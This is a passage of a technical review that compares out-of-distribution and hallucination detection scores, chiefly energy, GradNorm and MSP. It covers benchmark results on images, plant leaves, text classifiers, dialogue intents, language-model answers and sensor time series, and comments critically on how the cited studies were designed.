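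GradNorm compares better with MSP when the test also includes known classes with a changed appearance, such as corrupted photographs and drawings, and counts them as ID. Most methods lose more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet in this setting. MSP falls from 0.760 to 0.608 on near-OOD images and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far-OOD images, while GradNorm falls from 0.730 to 0.627 and from 0.903 to 0.835. GradNorm overtakes MSP on near-OOD images, and its lead on far-OOD images grows from 5 points to 11. Zhang and colleagues' table for this setting leaves out energy, so it doesn't show whether GradNorm would overtake energy too.

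### Training method and test set

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* varied how the classifier was trained. Besides ordinary cross-entropy training and outlier exposure, it used ARPL+CS, a method that learns reference points far from all the training classes. These are AUROC averages over six OOD datasets for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100:

| Training method | MSP | Energy | GradNorm |
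|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.787 | 0.799 | 0.633 |
| ARPL+CS | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.523 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.796 | 0.791 | 0.662 |

Energy beats GradNorm by 13 to 30 points whichever training method is used. This is good evidence that GradNorm's poor CIFAR results are not limited to the networks OpenOOD trained.

With CIFAR-10 and outlier exposure, however, GradNorm was the best score in the table, at 0.994 against 0.986 for energy. The paper then tested the same two scores on open-set recognition, where a model trains on some classes of a dataset and the unknowns are new classes, usually from the same dataset. GradNorm averaged 0.887 there and energy 0.928. The whole deficit comes from Tiny ImageNet, where GradNorm scored 0.606 and energy 0.802. GradNorm averaged about 0.01 higher than energy on the other three open-set tests, so the choice of test set can determine which score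 looks better.

The paper attributes energy's good results to its sensitivity to feature size, which tends to be larger for familiar images. But GradNorm depends on feature size even more directly, and it did much worse on CIFAR-100. The paper reports the size difference for features projected into two dimensions, while GradNorm sums the absolute values of all the features, so a network can have larger projected features for familiar images even if GradNorm does worse on it.

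Small changes to the training recipe also affect energy a great deal. One example is mixup, which trains a classifier on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the paper reports:

| Training recipe | Classification accuracy | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 epochs | 95.45% | 0.945 |
| 200 epochs with mixup | 95.81% | 0.835 |
| 100 epochs, different learning rates | 92.27% | 0.851 |

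Mixup made the classifier slightly more accurate but made the energy score 11 points worse at detection, lowering it from 0.945 to 0.835. MSP, the other standard score, fell less, from 0.934 to 0.878, and so overtook energy. In the open-set tests, energy's average barely changed (0.903 without mixup and 0.906 with it), so the harm from mixup depends on the test set.

On ImageNet, the paper tested changes in appearance separately from new classes and found that energy's advantage over MSP comes from changes in appearance. With a ResNet-50, energy detected artistic renditions of known classes with an AUROC of 0.870, against 0.805 for MSP. For corrupted photographs, energy reached 0.681 and MSP 0.646. Both reached 0.750 on new classes chosen to be hard to distinguish from the known ones, and MSP was slightly ahead on an easier selection (0.802 against 0.798).

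This counts as a success only if a change of appearance alone makes an input OOD. Otherwise, energy's extra sensitivity produces more false alarms.

Outlier exposure was nearly perfect on CIFAR-10 but was no longer ahead at this scale. With networks scored by their largest logit, the average AUROC for new classes was 0.841 after ordinary training, 0.808 after outlier exposure with scene photographs, and 0.711 after outlier exposure with a large collection of photographs from Flickr. Detection got worse as the auxiliary outliers got farther from the test images in the network's feature space. The paper didn't test energy fine-tuning, but that method also learns from auxiliary outliers, and Bitterwolf and colleagues' formula implies the same dependence.

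### Energy on eleven ImageNet networks

OpenOOD's main ImageNet results come from a single network. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, computed energy and other post-hoc scores on eleven public ImageNet classifiers, using the benchmark's five OOD datasets. These are the average AUROCs for six of them:

| Network | MSP | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.894 | 0.903 | 0.904 |
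| ViT-B/16, SWAG weights | 0.861 | 0.882 | 0.880 |
| ResNet-50, V1 weights | 0.811 | 0.839 | 0.836 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.806 | 0.770 | 0.720 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.803 | 0.737 | 0.574 |
| ResNet-50, V2 weights | 0.775 | 0.732 | 0.525 |

The result in the last row is close to guessing. V1 and V2 are ResNet-50 weights that differ only in the training recipe, but energy does 31 points worse on V2. Switching from MSP to energy on V1 gains 2.5 points, so the choice of network matters at least as much as the choice of score.

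Energy scored higher than MSP on five of the eleven networks, but its average over all eleven was lower (0.758 against 0.820). On six CIFAR-100 networks that Lee and Kang trained with one fixed recipe, energy scored higher (0.775 against 0.760).

OpenOOD's ImageNet table uses the V1 weights. Lee and Kang reproduced its near-OOD figure for energy to within 0.01 points, and their far-OOD figure was 0.7 points lower. The published result is therefore sound for that network, but that network is one of those on which energy works well.

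The identity that links energy to MSP suggests why energy can do so much worse than the largest logit. It can be rearranged as

$$-E(x) = z_{\max}(x) - \log \text{MSP}(x).$$

The second term is larger when the classifier is less confident, so it makes uncertain inputs look more familiar. Suppose an ID image has a largest logit of 7 and an MSP of 0.9, and an OOD image has a largest logit of 5.5 and an MSP of 0.1. Both the largest logit and MSP rank the two images correctly. But the images' energies are about −7.1 and −7.8, so energy ranks the OOD image as more familiar.

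This is unlikely to matter for a network that gives almost every image a confidence near 1, but it can matter a lot for one trained to spread its probabilities. Lee and Kang didn't test this explanation, but they excluded mixup and label smoothing (which replaces certain training labels with slightly uncertain ones) from their CIFAR-100 recipe because both change the geometry of the features.

### Fitting a score to one OOD dataset

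Lee and Kang's main experiment concerns detectors that learn from OOD images before testing. A common safeguard is to fit the detector on some images from an OOD dataset and test it on other images from the same dataset. This shows that the detector hasn't memorised individual images, but it may still have learned to recognise that dataset.

Lee and Kang split each OOD dataset in half and compared two protocols. With house numbers as the test set for a CIFAR-100 classifier, for example, the within protocol trained the detector on one half of the house numbers and tested it on the other. The hold-out protocol trained it on the benchmark's five other datasets and tested it on the same second half. Both protocols used the same ID images. Lee and Kang repeated this for every dataset and called the average difference in AUROC the inflation.

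They also needed a reference score that fits nothing on OOD data. Theirs, VarRatio, rescales the features by their spread and measures the squared distance $d_k(x)$ from an input's features to the centre of each class $k$. It then compares the smallest of these distances with their variance over the classes:

$$\text{VarRatio}(x) = \log\frac{\min_k d_k(x)}{\operatorname{Var}_k\big[d_k(x)\big]}.$$

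An input looks unfamiliar if it is far from every class and about equally far from each. The table compares this reference with fitted scores. "Reported" is the AUROC under the within protocol, and "kept" is the AUROC under the hold-out protocol.

| What the score fits on OOD images | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, kept | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
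| One constant, tuned on the designated validation set | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| One constant, tuned on the test dataset | 0.823 | 0.808 | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| A linear combination of 13 summary numbers | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.921 | 0.902 |
| A linear combination of all the features | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.989 | 0.917 |

On CIFAR-100, the linear score on all the features has a reported AUROC of 94.51%, but this falls to 74.70% on an unseen dataset, below the 80.84% of VarRatio, which requires no fitting. The difference is larger in FPR95. The linear score accepts a reported 26% of OOD images, but 80% on an unseen dataset, compared with 73% for VarRatio.

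The result is less severe on ImageNet, where the linear score's reported gain of 9.8 points over VarRatio shrinks to 2.5. Fitting did help, but by about a quarter of the reported amount.

The number of fitted parameters explains little of this. On the ImageNet classifiers, Lee and Kang replaced the linear combination of 13 numbers with progressively larger neural networks, up to about 540,000 parameters. The reported AUROC rose from 0.921 to 0.934, while the AUROC on unseen datasets fell from 0.902 to 0.898.

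Inflation was larger when the detector could tell which class an image was near. For example, house numbers might tend to land near the class "clock". A detector can learn that pattern, but it doesn't help with detecting textures or handwritten digits. Lee and Kang tested this by giving one detector the full list of class distances in a fixed order and another the same distances sorted by size, which hides the classes they belong to. On CIFAR-100, the inflation was 16.8 points with the fixed order and 6.8 with the sorted list. On ImageNet, it was 8.3 and 3.1. The fixed order led to more inflation on all 17 networks.

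For linear scores, they derive a formula for the gap. Let $\Delta_t$ be the displacement from the average ID input to the average input of OOD dataset $t$, and let $\theta_t$ be the angle between it and the average displacement of the other OOD datasets. With lengths and angles measured relative to the spread of the data, the within protocol improves the separation by

$$\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t).$$

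If every OOD dataset lay in the same direction from the ID data, the angle between their directions would be zero, and a detector fitted on one would work on all of them. For the 13 summary numbers, the average displacement length is 1.61 and the average cosine is 0.891, which gives a gap of about 0.18. For 13 random directions in feature space, the average length is only 0.55, but the average cosine is 0.403, which gives a larger gap of about 0.33. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the gaps calculated with the formula had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured gaps.

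Fitting on more datasets reduces the problem but does not remove it. With the unsorted distances on CIFAR-100, the AUROC on an unseen dataset rose from 0.670 after fitting on one other dataset to 0.761 after fitting on five, which is still below VarRatio's 0.808.

Tuning a single constant on OpenOOD's designated validation set, the usual practice for post-hoc scores, did not inflate the results. However, the validation images come from Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-100 and from OpenImage-O for ImageNet, and both collections also supply test images. Zhang and colleagues keep the validation and test classes separate, but one test dataset in each benchmark is still not entirely new to the tuned detector.

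### What this implies for gradient-based scores

Lee and Kang tested no gradient-based score. Their results can't show that GradNorm or GROOD has inflated figures, or that it doesn't.

At $T=1$, energy and GradNorm as published fit nothing on OOD images, so the loss of a fitted gain cannot explain GradNorm's failure on CIFAR-10. GradNorm's designers did compare layers and norms on their test datasets, which resembles tuning on the target. In Lee and Kang's experiment, tuning one constant that way inflated AUROC by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100, and by 3.7 on the worst network. If the effects of design choices are similar in size, they are far too small to explain a fall of more than 30 points. But this extrapolates from a distance-based score, and several choices together could have a larger effect.

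The concern applies more directly to Lee and AlRegib's detector, whose AUROC of 0.998 on house numbers was in effect measured under the within protocol. That detector uses only the size of the gradient for each set of weights. A detector that used the whole last-layer gradient would also have access to class identity, because each entry of that gradient belongs to a particular class. The sorting experiment suggests that such a detector would be more vulnerable.

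### A plant disease classifier

Energy fine-tuning also learns from OOD images, but it is usually tested on different OOD datasets, which makes its tests closer to the hold-out protocol. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tried it on a practical task, classifying photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The dataset has 15,675 images, and the classifier is a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The OOD test images show cars, textures and flowers. The auxiliary outliers are 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a collection of objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes.

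The figures are AUROC except in the last column. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the five classes.

| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 0.934 |
| Energy, post-hoc | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 | 0.934 |
| Five separate yes-or-no outputs | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 | 0.942 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 | 0.936 |
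| Energy fine-tuning | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 | 0.923 |
| Extra class for outliers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.944 |

The table hardly supports Shah's description of post-hoc energy as a "meaningful improvement" over MSP. Energy is three points better on cars, practically equal on textures and a point worse on flowers. Neither score is useful on cars or flowers, where both accept at least 99% of OOD images at the FPR95 threshold.

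Energy fine-tuning, by contrast, worked very well on images from datasets not used in its training. FPR95 fell to 31% on cars, 23% on textures and 21% on flowers. Shah set the two energy margins at the median energies of the ID and auxiliary validation images instead of copying Liu and colleagues' values, which is sensible because the scale of the logits differs between networks. Balanced accuracy fell by 1.1 points, and whether the better detection justifies that loss depends on how often unfamiliar images appear. Shah reports no repeated runs or error bars, so the loss in accuracy could be due to chance, but the gains in detection are much too large to be.

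The baseline classifier's features already contained much of the missing information. A score based on the distance to the five nearest training images had an AUROC of 0.81 on flowers without any fine-tuning, and 0.98 after energy fine-tuning. (Shah's text gives MSP an AUROC of 0.58 on flowers, against 0.415 in the table. The two add up to almost exactly 1, as they would if one calculation had the sign of the score reversed.)

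Training the classifier with a sixth class for the outliers, the simplest way to use them, gives the best result in the table. Shah leaves this method out of the ranking because it assumes labelled OOD data from the start. But energy fine-tuning and outlier exposure use the same 1,600 images and also treat them as OOD. In practice, the methods differ in that adding a sixth class requires retraining the plant classifier from the ImageNet weights, while the other two methods start from a finished classifier.

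The near-perfect scores also suggest that the test was easy for any method that had seen outliers. Close-up photographs of apple leaves look much alike, and almost anything else looks different. Shah says a deployed system would encounter leaves from other crops, but did not test any. Those leaves would be a much harder near-OOD test than flowers, and the auxiliary images of miscellaneous objects might help far less.

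## Tests on text classification and language models

In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) compared energy, GradNorm and six other post-hoc scores. They added a classification layer to RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of English text, and fine-tuned the model on seven tasks, five times each with different random seeds. They used the settings recommended in each score's original paper.

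### Headlines, tweets and shuffled words

The main classifier sorts news headlines into seven categories. The near-OOD sets are headlines from ten other categories and a collection of tweets, and the far-OOD sets are reviews of films, restaurants and other businesses. There is also a set of texts in nine other languages. Finally, Baran and colleagues made nonsense headlines by mixing up all the words within a category, keeping the number of words in each headline. The figures are AUROC:

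| OOD test set | MSP | Energy | GradNorm | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, new categories | 0.742 | 0.776 | 0.772 | 0.801 |
| Tweets | 0.748 | 0.848 | 0.818 | 0.929 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.966 | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| SST-2 film review sentences | 0.842 | 0.926 | 0.908 | 0.964 |
| Yelp business reviews | 0.953 | 0.986 | 0.978 | 0.995 |
| Other languages | 0.951 | 0.987 | 0.978 | 0.996 |
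| Shuffled words, known categories | 0.590 | 0.601 | 0.605 | 0.676 |
| Shuffled words, new categories | 0.805 | 0.849 | 0.850 | 0.887 |

Energy beats GradNorm on all six sets of real text, by 0.4 to 3 points, and the two nearly tie on shuffled words. Both beat MSP in every test. GradNorm does far better here than on CIFAR-10 images, where it trailed energy by more than 30 points in the OpenOOD benchmark.

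The nearest-neighbour score, based on distances between features, beats both energy and GradNorm on every set. The difference is largest for tweets, where its FPR95 is 34.4%, compared with 55.7% for energy and 65.1% for GradNorm.

Some of the far-OOD results may depend more on length than on content. IMDB and SST-2 both contain opinions about films, but IMDB reviews average 231 words, while SST-2 sentences average about ten, the same as the headlines. At the FPR95 threshold, Energy accepts 2.4% of the IMDB reviews and 35.8% of the SST-2 sentences. Greater length can also make detection worse. ViM, which combines features and logits, is among the best scores on tweets but accepts 86.5% of the IMDB reviews. Baran and colleagues suspect that ViM has trouble with long texts when the classifier was trained on short ones.

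All the scores are poor at detecting shuffled headlines when the words come from known categories, even though the headlines are nonsense to a human reader. Baran and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model still behaves much like a bag-of-words model, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order.

### New topics and new sources

A second set of experiments separates semantic shift from background shift, a change in the source or style of a text that doesn't depend on its class. For semantic shift, Baran and colleagues used posts from internet newsgroups about computers, politics and sports. They trained a classifier on the four or five subtopics within one of these areas and tested it on posts from the other two. These are the FPR95 results:

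| Training topic, OOD topic | MSP | Energy | GradNorm | Nearest neighbour | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, politics | 55.9% | 20.9% | 31.0% | 17.3% | 7.2% |
| Computers, sports | 61.4% | 30.8% | 39.7% | 29.6% | 14.1% |
| Politics, computers | 38.4% | 22.0% | 28.1% | 22.8% | 9.4% |
| Politics, sports | 55.8% | 35.6% | 42.5% | 35.8% | 16.2% |
| Sports, computers | 27.9% | 18.1% | 18.2% | 11.8% | 6.0% |
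| Sports, politics | 30.5% | 21.0% | 21.0% | 17.7% | 9.1% |

Energy improves on MSP by 9 to 35 points. GradNorm also improves on MSP in every pair but never beats energy. The nearest-neighbour score is slightly worse than energy for the politics classifier, although its AUROC is higher than energy's in all six pairs.

For background shift, the classifiers judge whether a review is positive or negative, and the OOD reviews come from a different collection. The labels stay the same. Here energy and GradNorm lose their advantage, as the AUROCs show:

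| Training reviews, OOD reviews | MSP | Energy | GradNorm | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, SST-2 | 0.853 | 0.843 | 0.778 | 0.978 |
| IMDB, Yelp | 0.760 | 0.749 | 0.662 | 0.975 |
| SST-2, IMDB | 0.832 | 0.827 | 0.703 | 0.872 |
| SST-2, Yelp | 0.757 | 0.750 | 0.613 | 0.878 |
| Yelp, IMDB | 0.795 | 0.792 | 0.717 | 0.847 |
| Yelp, SST-2 | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.861 | 0.985 |

Energy is within about a point of MSP in every row, and the algebra of two classes explains why. Let $\bar z$ be the average of the two logits and $d$ the gap between them. At $T=1$,

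$$E = -\bar z - \log\left(e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}\right), \qquad \text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

If the average of a two-class classifier's logits barely varies, as ordinary training encourages, energy and maximum softmax probability (MSP) both depend only on the gap between the two logits and rank texts in the same order. With more classes, energy can also use the logits of the losing classes, but a two-class classifier has only one losing class, and MSP already takes it into account.

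GradNorm is 5 to 14 points worse than MSP. With two classes, its output factor ranks texts in the same order as MSP, so the gap must come from the feature norm. As with images, a small difference in norm can outweigh the output factor when the classifier is confident.

This explains why the two scores don't improve on MSP, but MSP itself also does poorly, probably because the classifier still works on reviews from an unfamiliar source. "Terrible" is negative in both a film review and a restaurant review, so the classifier can be confident and correct about either. The features still contain information about the source, since a nearest-neighbour search separates Yelp from IMDB reviews with an AUROC of 0.975, but the last layer reduces 768 features to two logits and loses most of that information.

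Flagging a review that the classifier labels correctly would discard a good answer, as with the unfamiliar apes in Jaeger and colleagues' example. Baran and colleagues report accuracy only on ID text, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) had already found a similar split. The classifier's confidence scores detected semantic shift better than models of text density did, but the density models were better at detecting background shift. Density models failed to detect texts with repetition or small changes, and confidence scores missed most of the specially designed hard cases.

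### Unsupported requests to a dialogue system

The energy score had a clearer success in dialogue systems, which have to recognise requests they can't handle. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) tested it on CLINC-Full, a dataset of short requests with 150 supported intents. The test set has 4,500 supported requests and 1,000 unsupported ones. The classifier was a BiLSTM, an older kind of recurrent network.

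MSP caught 41.4% of the unsupported requests, and energy caught 68.1%. Switching from MSP to energy also raised the F1 score, which combines the share of unsupported requests caught with the share of rejections that were correct, from 44.86 to 69.64. On a version with half as much training data per intent, F1 rose from 36.60 to 66.52. These scores depend on a chosen threshold, and the main results include no AUROC, so part of the gain could come from a better-placed threshold.

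Wu and colleagues then added training with 100 labelled unsupported requests. Their margin objective takes pairs of requests, one supported and one not, and penalises the classifier unless the unsupported one has an energy at least $m$ higher:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; m + E(x_{\text{ID}}) - E(x_{\text{OOD}}))\big].$$

With the best margin, 19, a supported request with an energy of −12 and an unsupported one with −5 have a gap of 7, so the penalty is 19 − 7 = 12. Liu and colleagues had dropped a similar objective for images, but this one raised F1 on dialogue requests from 69.64 to 74.06.

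The table compares it with two other ways of using the same 100 requests. The entropy penalty makes the classifier less certain about unsupported requests, and the two-margin loss is Liu and colleagues' energy fine-tuning. GDA is a score based on the Mahalanobis distance to the centre of each intent. All figures are F1 for unsupported requests:

| Detection score | No unsupported requests in training | Entropy penalty | Two margins | Single margin |
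|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 44.86 | 53.93 | 56.86 | 59.96 |
| GDA | 65.79 | 68.82 | 66.41 | 68.73 |
| Energy | 69.64 | | | 74.06 |

With GDA, the single margin did no better than the entropy penalty, though both did better than training without unsupported requests. Wu and colleagues suggest that an energy-based objective may not suit a distance-based detector.

The two-margin loss was designed for the energy score, but the table leaves that combination empty and reports the loss only with other scores. The table therefore doesn't show that a single margin improves on ordinary energy fine-tuning. In a separate experiment that used the energy score, the single margin did beat the entropy penalty.

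Adding a class for unsupported requests did worst here, with an F1 of 31.08, though an extra class was the best method in Shah's test on apple leaves. One difference is that Shah had about one outlier for every ten leaf images, while the dialogue classifier had one for every 150 supported requests.

### Possible causes of the uneven results

Energy helps with headlines and dialogue requests but not with reviews. This may be because the review classifier has only two classes and the shift leaves the label set unchanged. RoBERTa's pretraining on broad text may also matter, because it could help a film-review classifier correctly classify restaurant reviews.

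Only the effect of familiar labels has something close to a controlled test. The two sets of shuffled headlines use the same seven-class classifier and the same shuffling, but one takes its words from known categories and the other from new ones. Energy's AUROC is 0.601 for known categories and 0.849 for new ones, and GradNorm's results are nearly identical to Energy's. Both scores therefore respond strongly to unfamiliar categories and weakly to unfamiliar word order. But shuffling is artificial, so this comparison doesn't show how much familiar labels contribute to the poor results on reviews.

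The tweet results suggest that familiar labels aren't the whole explanation. The tweets cover topics similar to the news categories and differ mainly in style, but energy still beats MSP by ten points.

No experiment here isolates the effect of the number of classes. The two-class algebra shows why energy can't do much better than MSP on reviews, but the review and newsgroup classifiers also differ in the kind of shift, the amount of training data and the length of the texts. Merging the seven headline categories into two and repeating the tests would give a cleaner comparison.

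Baran and colleagues also didn't test pretraining as a cause, because they used RoBERTa throughout. The BiLSTM results show that energy can beat MSP without a pretrained transformer. Pretraining doesn't guarantee good detection either, since Li and colleagues found very high FPR95 for energy and other logit-based scores with BART, another pretrained text model.

### From a few classes to a whole vocabulary

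A large language model also produces logits and a softmax, but its "classes" are tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its answers. It selects one token at a time from a vocabulary that can contain more than 100,000. Tests on these models also usually aim to catch wrong or unsupported answers, often called hallucinations, rather than unfamiliar inputs.

The energy formula still works at each step $t$, with the sum taken over the vocabulary. *D²HScore* (2025) defines the energy of an answer as the average over its $n$ tokens:

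$$E_{\text{answer}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} T\log\sum_{v} e^{z_{t,v}/T}.$$

One difficulty with language models is that many tokens can be right at once, whereas the classes in an ordinary classifier are meant to exclude each other. An answer to "What is the capital of France?" could begin with "Paris", "The" or "It", so a low probability for each doesn't imply uncertainty about the fact.

A large vocabulary also allows many plausible tokens to lower the energy together. The energy can be at most 2.3 below the negative of the largest logit with ten classes, but up to 11.5 below it with 100,000 tokens. A step with 100 equally likely tokens at a logit of 12 has an energy of −16.6, while a step with a single dominant token at a logit of 15 has an energy of −15, if all other tokens are negligible. The first step therefore counts as more familiar, even though its prediction is much less certain.

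Another problem is that the energy at a given step doesn't depend on which token the model picks. If the model picks "Lyon" instead of "Paris", the energy at that step stays the same, and only the energy at later steps can differ.

Several papers use "energy" for a different quantity that does depend on the chosen token. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) uses the name for two scores, the negative log-probability of each token in a text and the negative of its logit. At $T=1$, the two are related by

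$$-z_{t,y_t} = E_t - \log p_t(y_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at step $t$. The negative logit is thus the ordinary energy plus the negative log-probability, and a good result for it isn't necessarily a good result for the energy score.

Averaging over tokens is also a problem because most tokens in an answer give little indication of whether it is right. If a twenty-token sentence has one wrong date, the date may account for only one or two of the twenty terms in the average.

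### Energy on language model answers

Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *HIDE and Seek*, tested vocabulary-wide energy on four question-answering datasets. They compared it with perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and with their own method, HIDE, which measures how strongly the model's internal representations of the question and the answer depend on each other. These are the average AUROCs for detecting wrong answers from five models:

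| Model | Perplexity | Energy | HIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.568 | 0.400 | 0.713 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.456 | 0.366 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.567 | 0.423 | 0.736 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.451 | 0.575 | 0.733 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.443 | 0.767 | 0.732 |

Energy's result is below 0.5 on all three Llama models, so their wrong answers tended to have lower energy than their right ones. Reversing the score would raise the result for Llama-3-8B to 0.634 but lower it for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to 0.233. Someone using energy on a new model would need labelled answers to know which direction to use.

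The contrast is even greater on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where energy's AUROC is 0.274 for Llama-3-8B and 0.923 for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The Gemma figure needs some caution because energy's correlation with correctness for that model on TriviaQA is −0.13 under one automatic method of marking answers and 0.28 under another.

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) had more consistent success with the negative logits of the chosen tokens. The method samples several answers to a question and groups those with the same meaning. It averages the negative logits within each answer, sums these averages for each group, and divides by the total number of answers. If five answers each have an average logit of 20, a group of four gets −16 and a group of one gets −4. A group therefore gets a lower (better) score when more answers agree or when their logits are higher.

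They compared the method with semantic entropy, which measures how widely the sampled answers vary in meaning. The method's AUROC was higher in all four tests, by 2.8 to 5.9 points. On TriviaQA, it was 0.748 versus 0.696 for semantic entropy with Qwen3-8B, and 0.810 versus 0.751 with ERNIE-21B-A3B.

Semantic Energy is most useful when all the sampled answers agree. Semantic entropy is then zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC is 0.5. Semantic Energy reached 0.589 to 0.667 on these questions. But log-probabilities also vary between such questions, and Ma and colleagues compared the method only with semantic entropy. Replacing the logits with log-probabilities in the same formula would show whether the gain comes from the logits.

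They acknowledge that logits aren't strictly energies, and say this is because the training loss doesn't depend on the logits' scale. The loss does depend on scale, but adding the same constant to every logit leaves it unchanged. This is also true of image classifiers, but in a language model the constant can differ at every token.

Energy has also had mixed results in judging whole texts. *Trust The Typical* (2026) used it to detect unsafe text and found AUROCs of only 0.46 to 0.59, with an FPR95 of at least 92%. Unsafe text can be ordinary in style and vocabulary, so there is little reason for it to look unfamiliar.

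By contrast, *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) trained an energy-based detector to tell text written by language models from text written by people. It reached 98.7% accuracy and an F1 of 99.4 on RAID, a benchmark for this task. If both figures come from the same threshold, and the F1 is for one class, at least 95% of the test texts must belong to that class. Always predicting that class would then give at least 95% accuracy, and the detector would improve on this by less than 4 percentage points.

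### Gradients on language model answers

A gradient score for an answer has to combine many tokens. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, average the probabilities of the chosen tokens and differentiate this average with respect to the model's weights. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the probability at step $t$, their score is

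$$\left\lVert\frac{1}{n}\sum_t g_t\right\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\left(\sum_t \lVert g_t\rVert^2 + \sum_{t\ne s} g_t^{\top}g_s\right).$$

The second sum measures whether the tokens depend on the weights in similar ways. For two tokens with gradients of length 1, the score is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0.5 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they are opposite. An average of the separate squared norms would be 1 in all three cases.

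The score estimates how much the prediction would vary if the weights were slightly different, assuming that every weight is equally uncertain. Grünefeld and colleagues also compute an output score from the average of $p(1-p)$ over the chosen tokens, which needs no gradient. They tested both on four language models, using TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The figures are AUROC for predicting whether an answer is correct:

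| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Output variance | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Asking the model to assess its answer | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The gradient norm alone performs close to chance on TriviaQA. Adding it to the output variance gives a small but statistically significant gain on TruthfulQA and no significant gain on TriviaQA. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that a model can be equally confident in right and wrong facts, whereas misconceptions create a conflict between the popular answer and the true one.

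As with energy, the relationship between gradient norm and correctness reversed for some models. A classifier trained on the scores from three models did no better than chance on the fourth.

Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026), in *Grad Detect*, got much better results by using the gradient's direction and learning from labelled answers. Their method works in four steps:

1. Add a fixed reply such as "Sure" to the question and compute the gradient of its loss in each layer of the model.
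2. Average these gradients separately over questions that the model answered correctly and ones that it answered incorrectly.
3. For a new question, measure how closely each layer's gradient points in the same direction as these averages.
4. Feed the similarities to a small transformer trained to predict whether the answer is right.

On TriviaQA, the gradient method had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86 across eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, compared with 0.73 to 0.79 for the softmax confidence score and 0.74 to 0.81 for semantic entropy. The gradient method took about twice as long as ordinary inference, while semantic entropy needed ten sampled answers.

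Confidence and semantic entropy don't use labelled answers, so a classifier trained on the model's internal activations is a fairer baseline. It scored 0.69 to 0.77, which is 9 to 14 points below the gradient method on the same model. But this classifier used only the last layer, while the gradient method used every layer. An equally flexible classifier trained on activations from every layer would show how much the gradients add.

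Kamat and colleagues say that the last five layers hold over 97% of the useful signal. However, the first five layers alone keep 96% to 97% of the full accuracy, so the signal seems to be repeated throughout the network. The main results don't include a predictor trained on one dataset and tested on another. Lee and Kang's experiments on images showed how much worse a learned detector can perform in that situation.

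Neither of these gradient studies includes an energy baseline, and Chatterjee and colleagues tested energy without a gradient score. AUROCs from different papers aren't comparable either, because the papers use different models and mark answers differently. For example, semantic entropy on TriviaQA has an average AUROC of 0.55 in Grünefeld and colleagues' tests, 0.70 and 0.75 in Ma and colleagues', and up to 0.81 in Kamat and colleagues'.

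A common benchmark could remove these differences. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 hallucination detection methods under one protocol on 17 datasets, including summaries, code and mathematics. The best methods varied with the task and the language model. Access to a model's internal signals raised the best achievable performance but didn't reliably improve detection.

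## Tests on time series, medical tables and graphs

Classifiers for sensor readings and patient records often have few classes and no large pretrained network to start from. Energy scores helped little with the two-class review classifiers in the text tests, so these tasks are a harder test of whether the gains carry over. Graphs, unlike photographs, include known links between inputs, which can help a detector.

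### Sensor recordings with half the classes held out

In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) tested eight post-hoc methods on 13 datasets of multichannel time series, from pen strokes with two channels to a dataset with 963. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on half the classes and used the other half as OOD inputs. They did not mix datasets because very different kinds of data, such as brain recordings and factory sensor readings, can be easy to tell apart.

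Detection was much worse with an LSTM (a recurrent network) than with a one-dimensional ResNet or a transformer. The ResNet was slightly ahead of the transformer on average.

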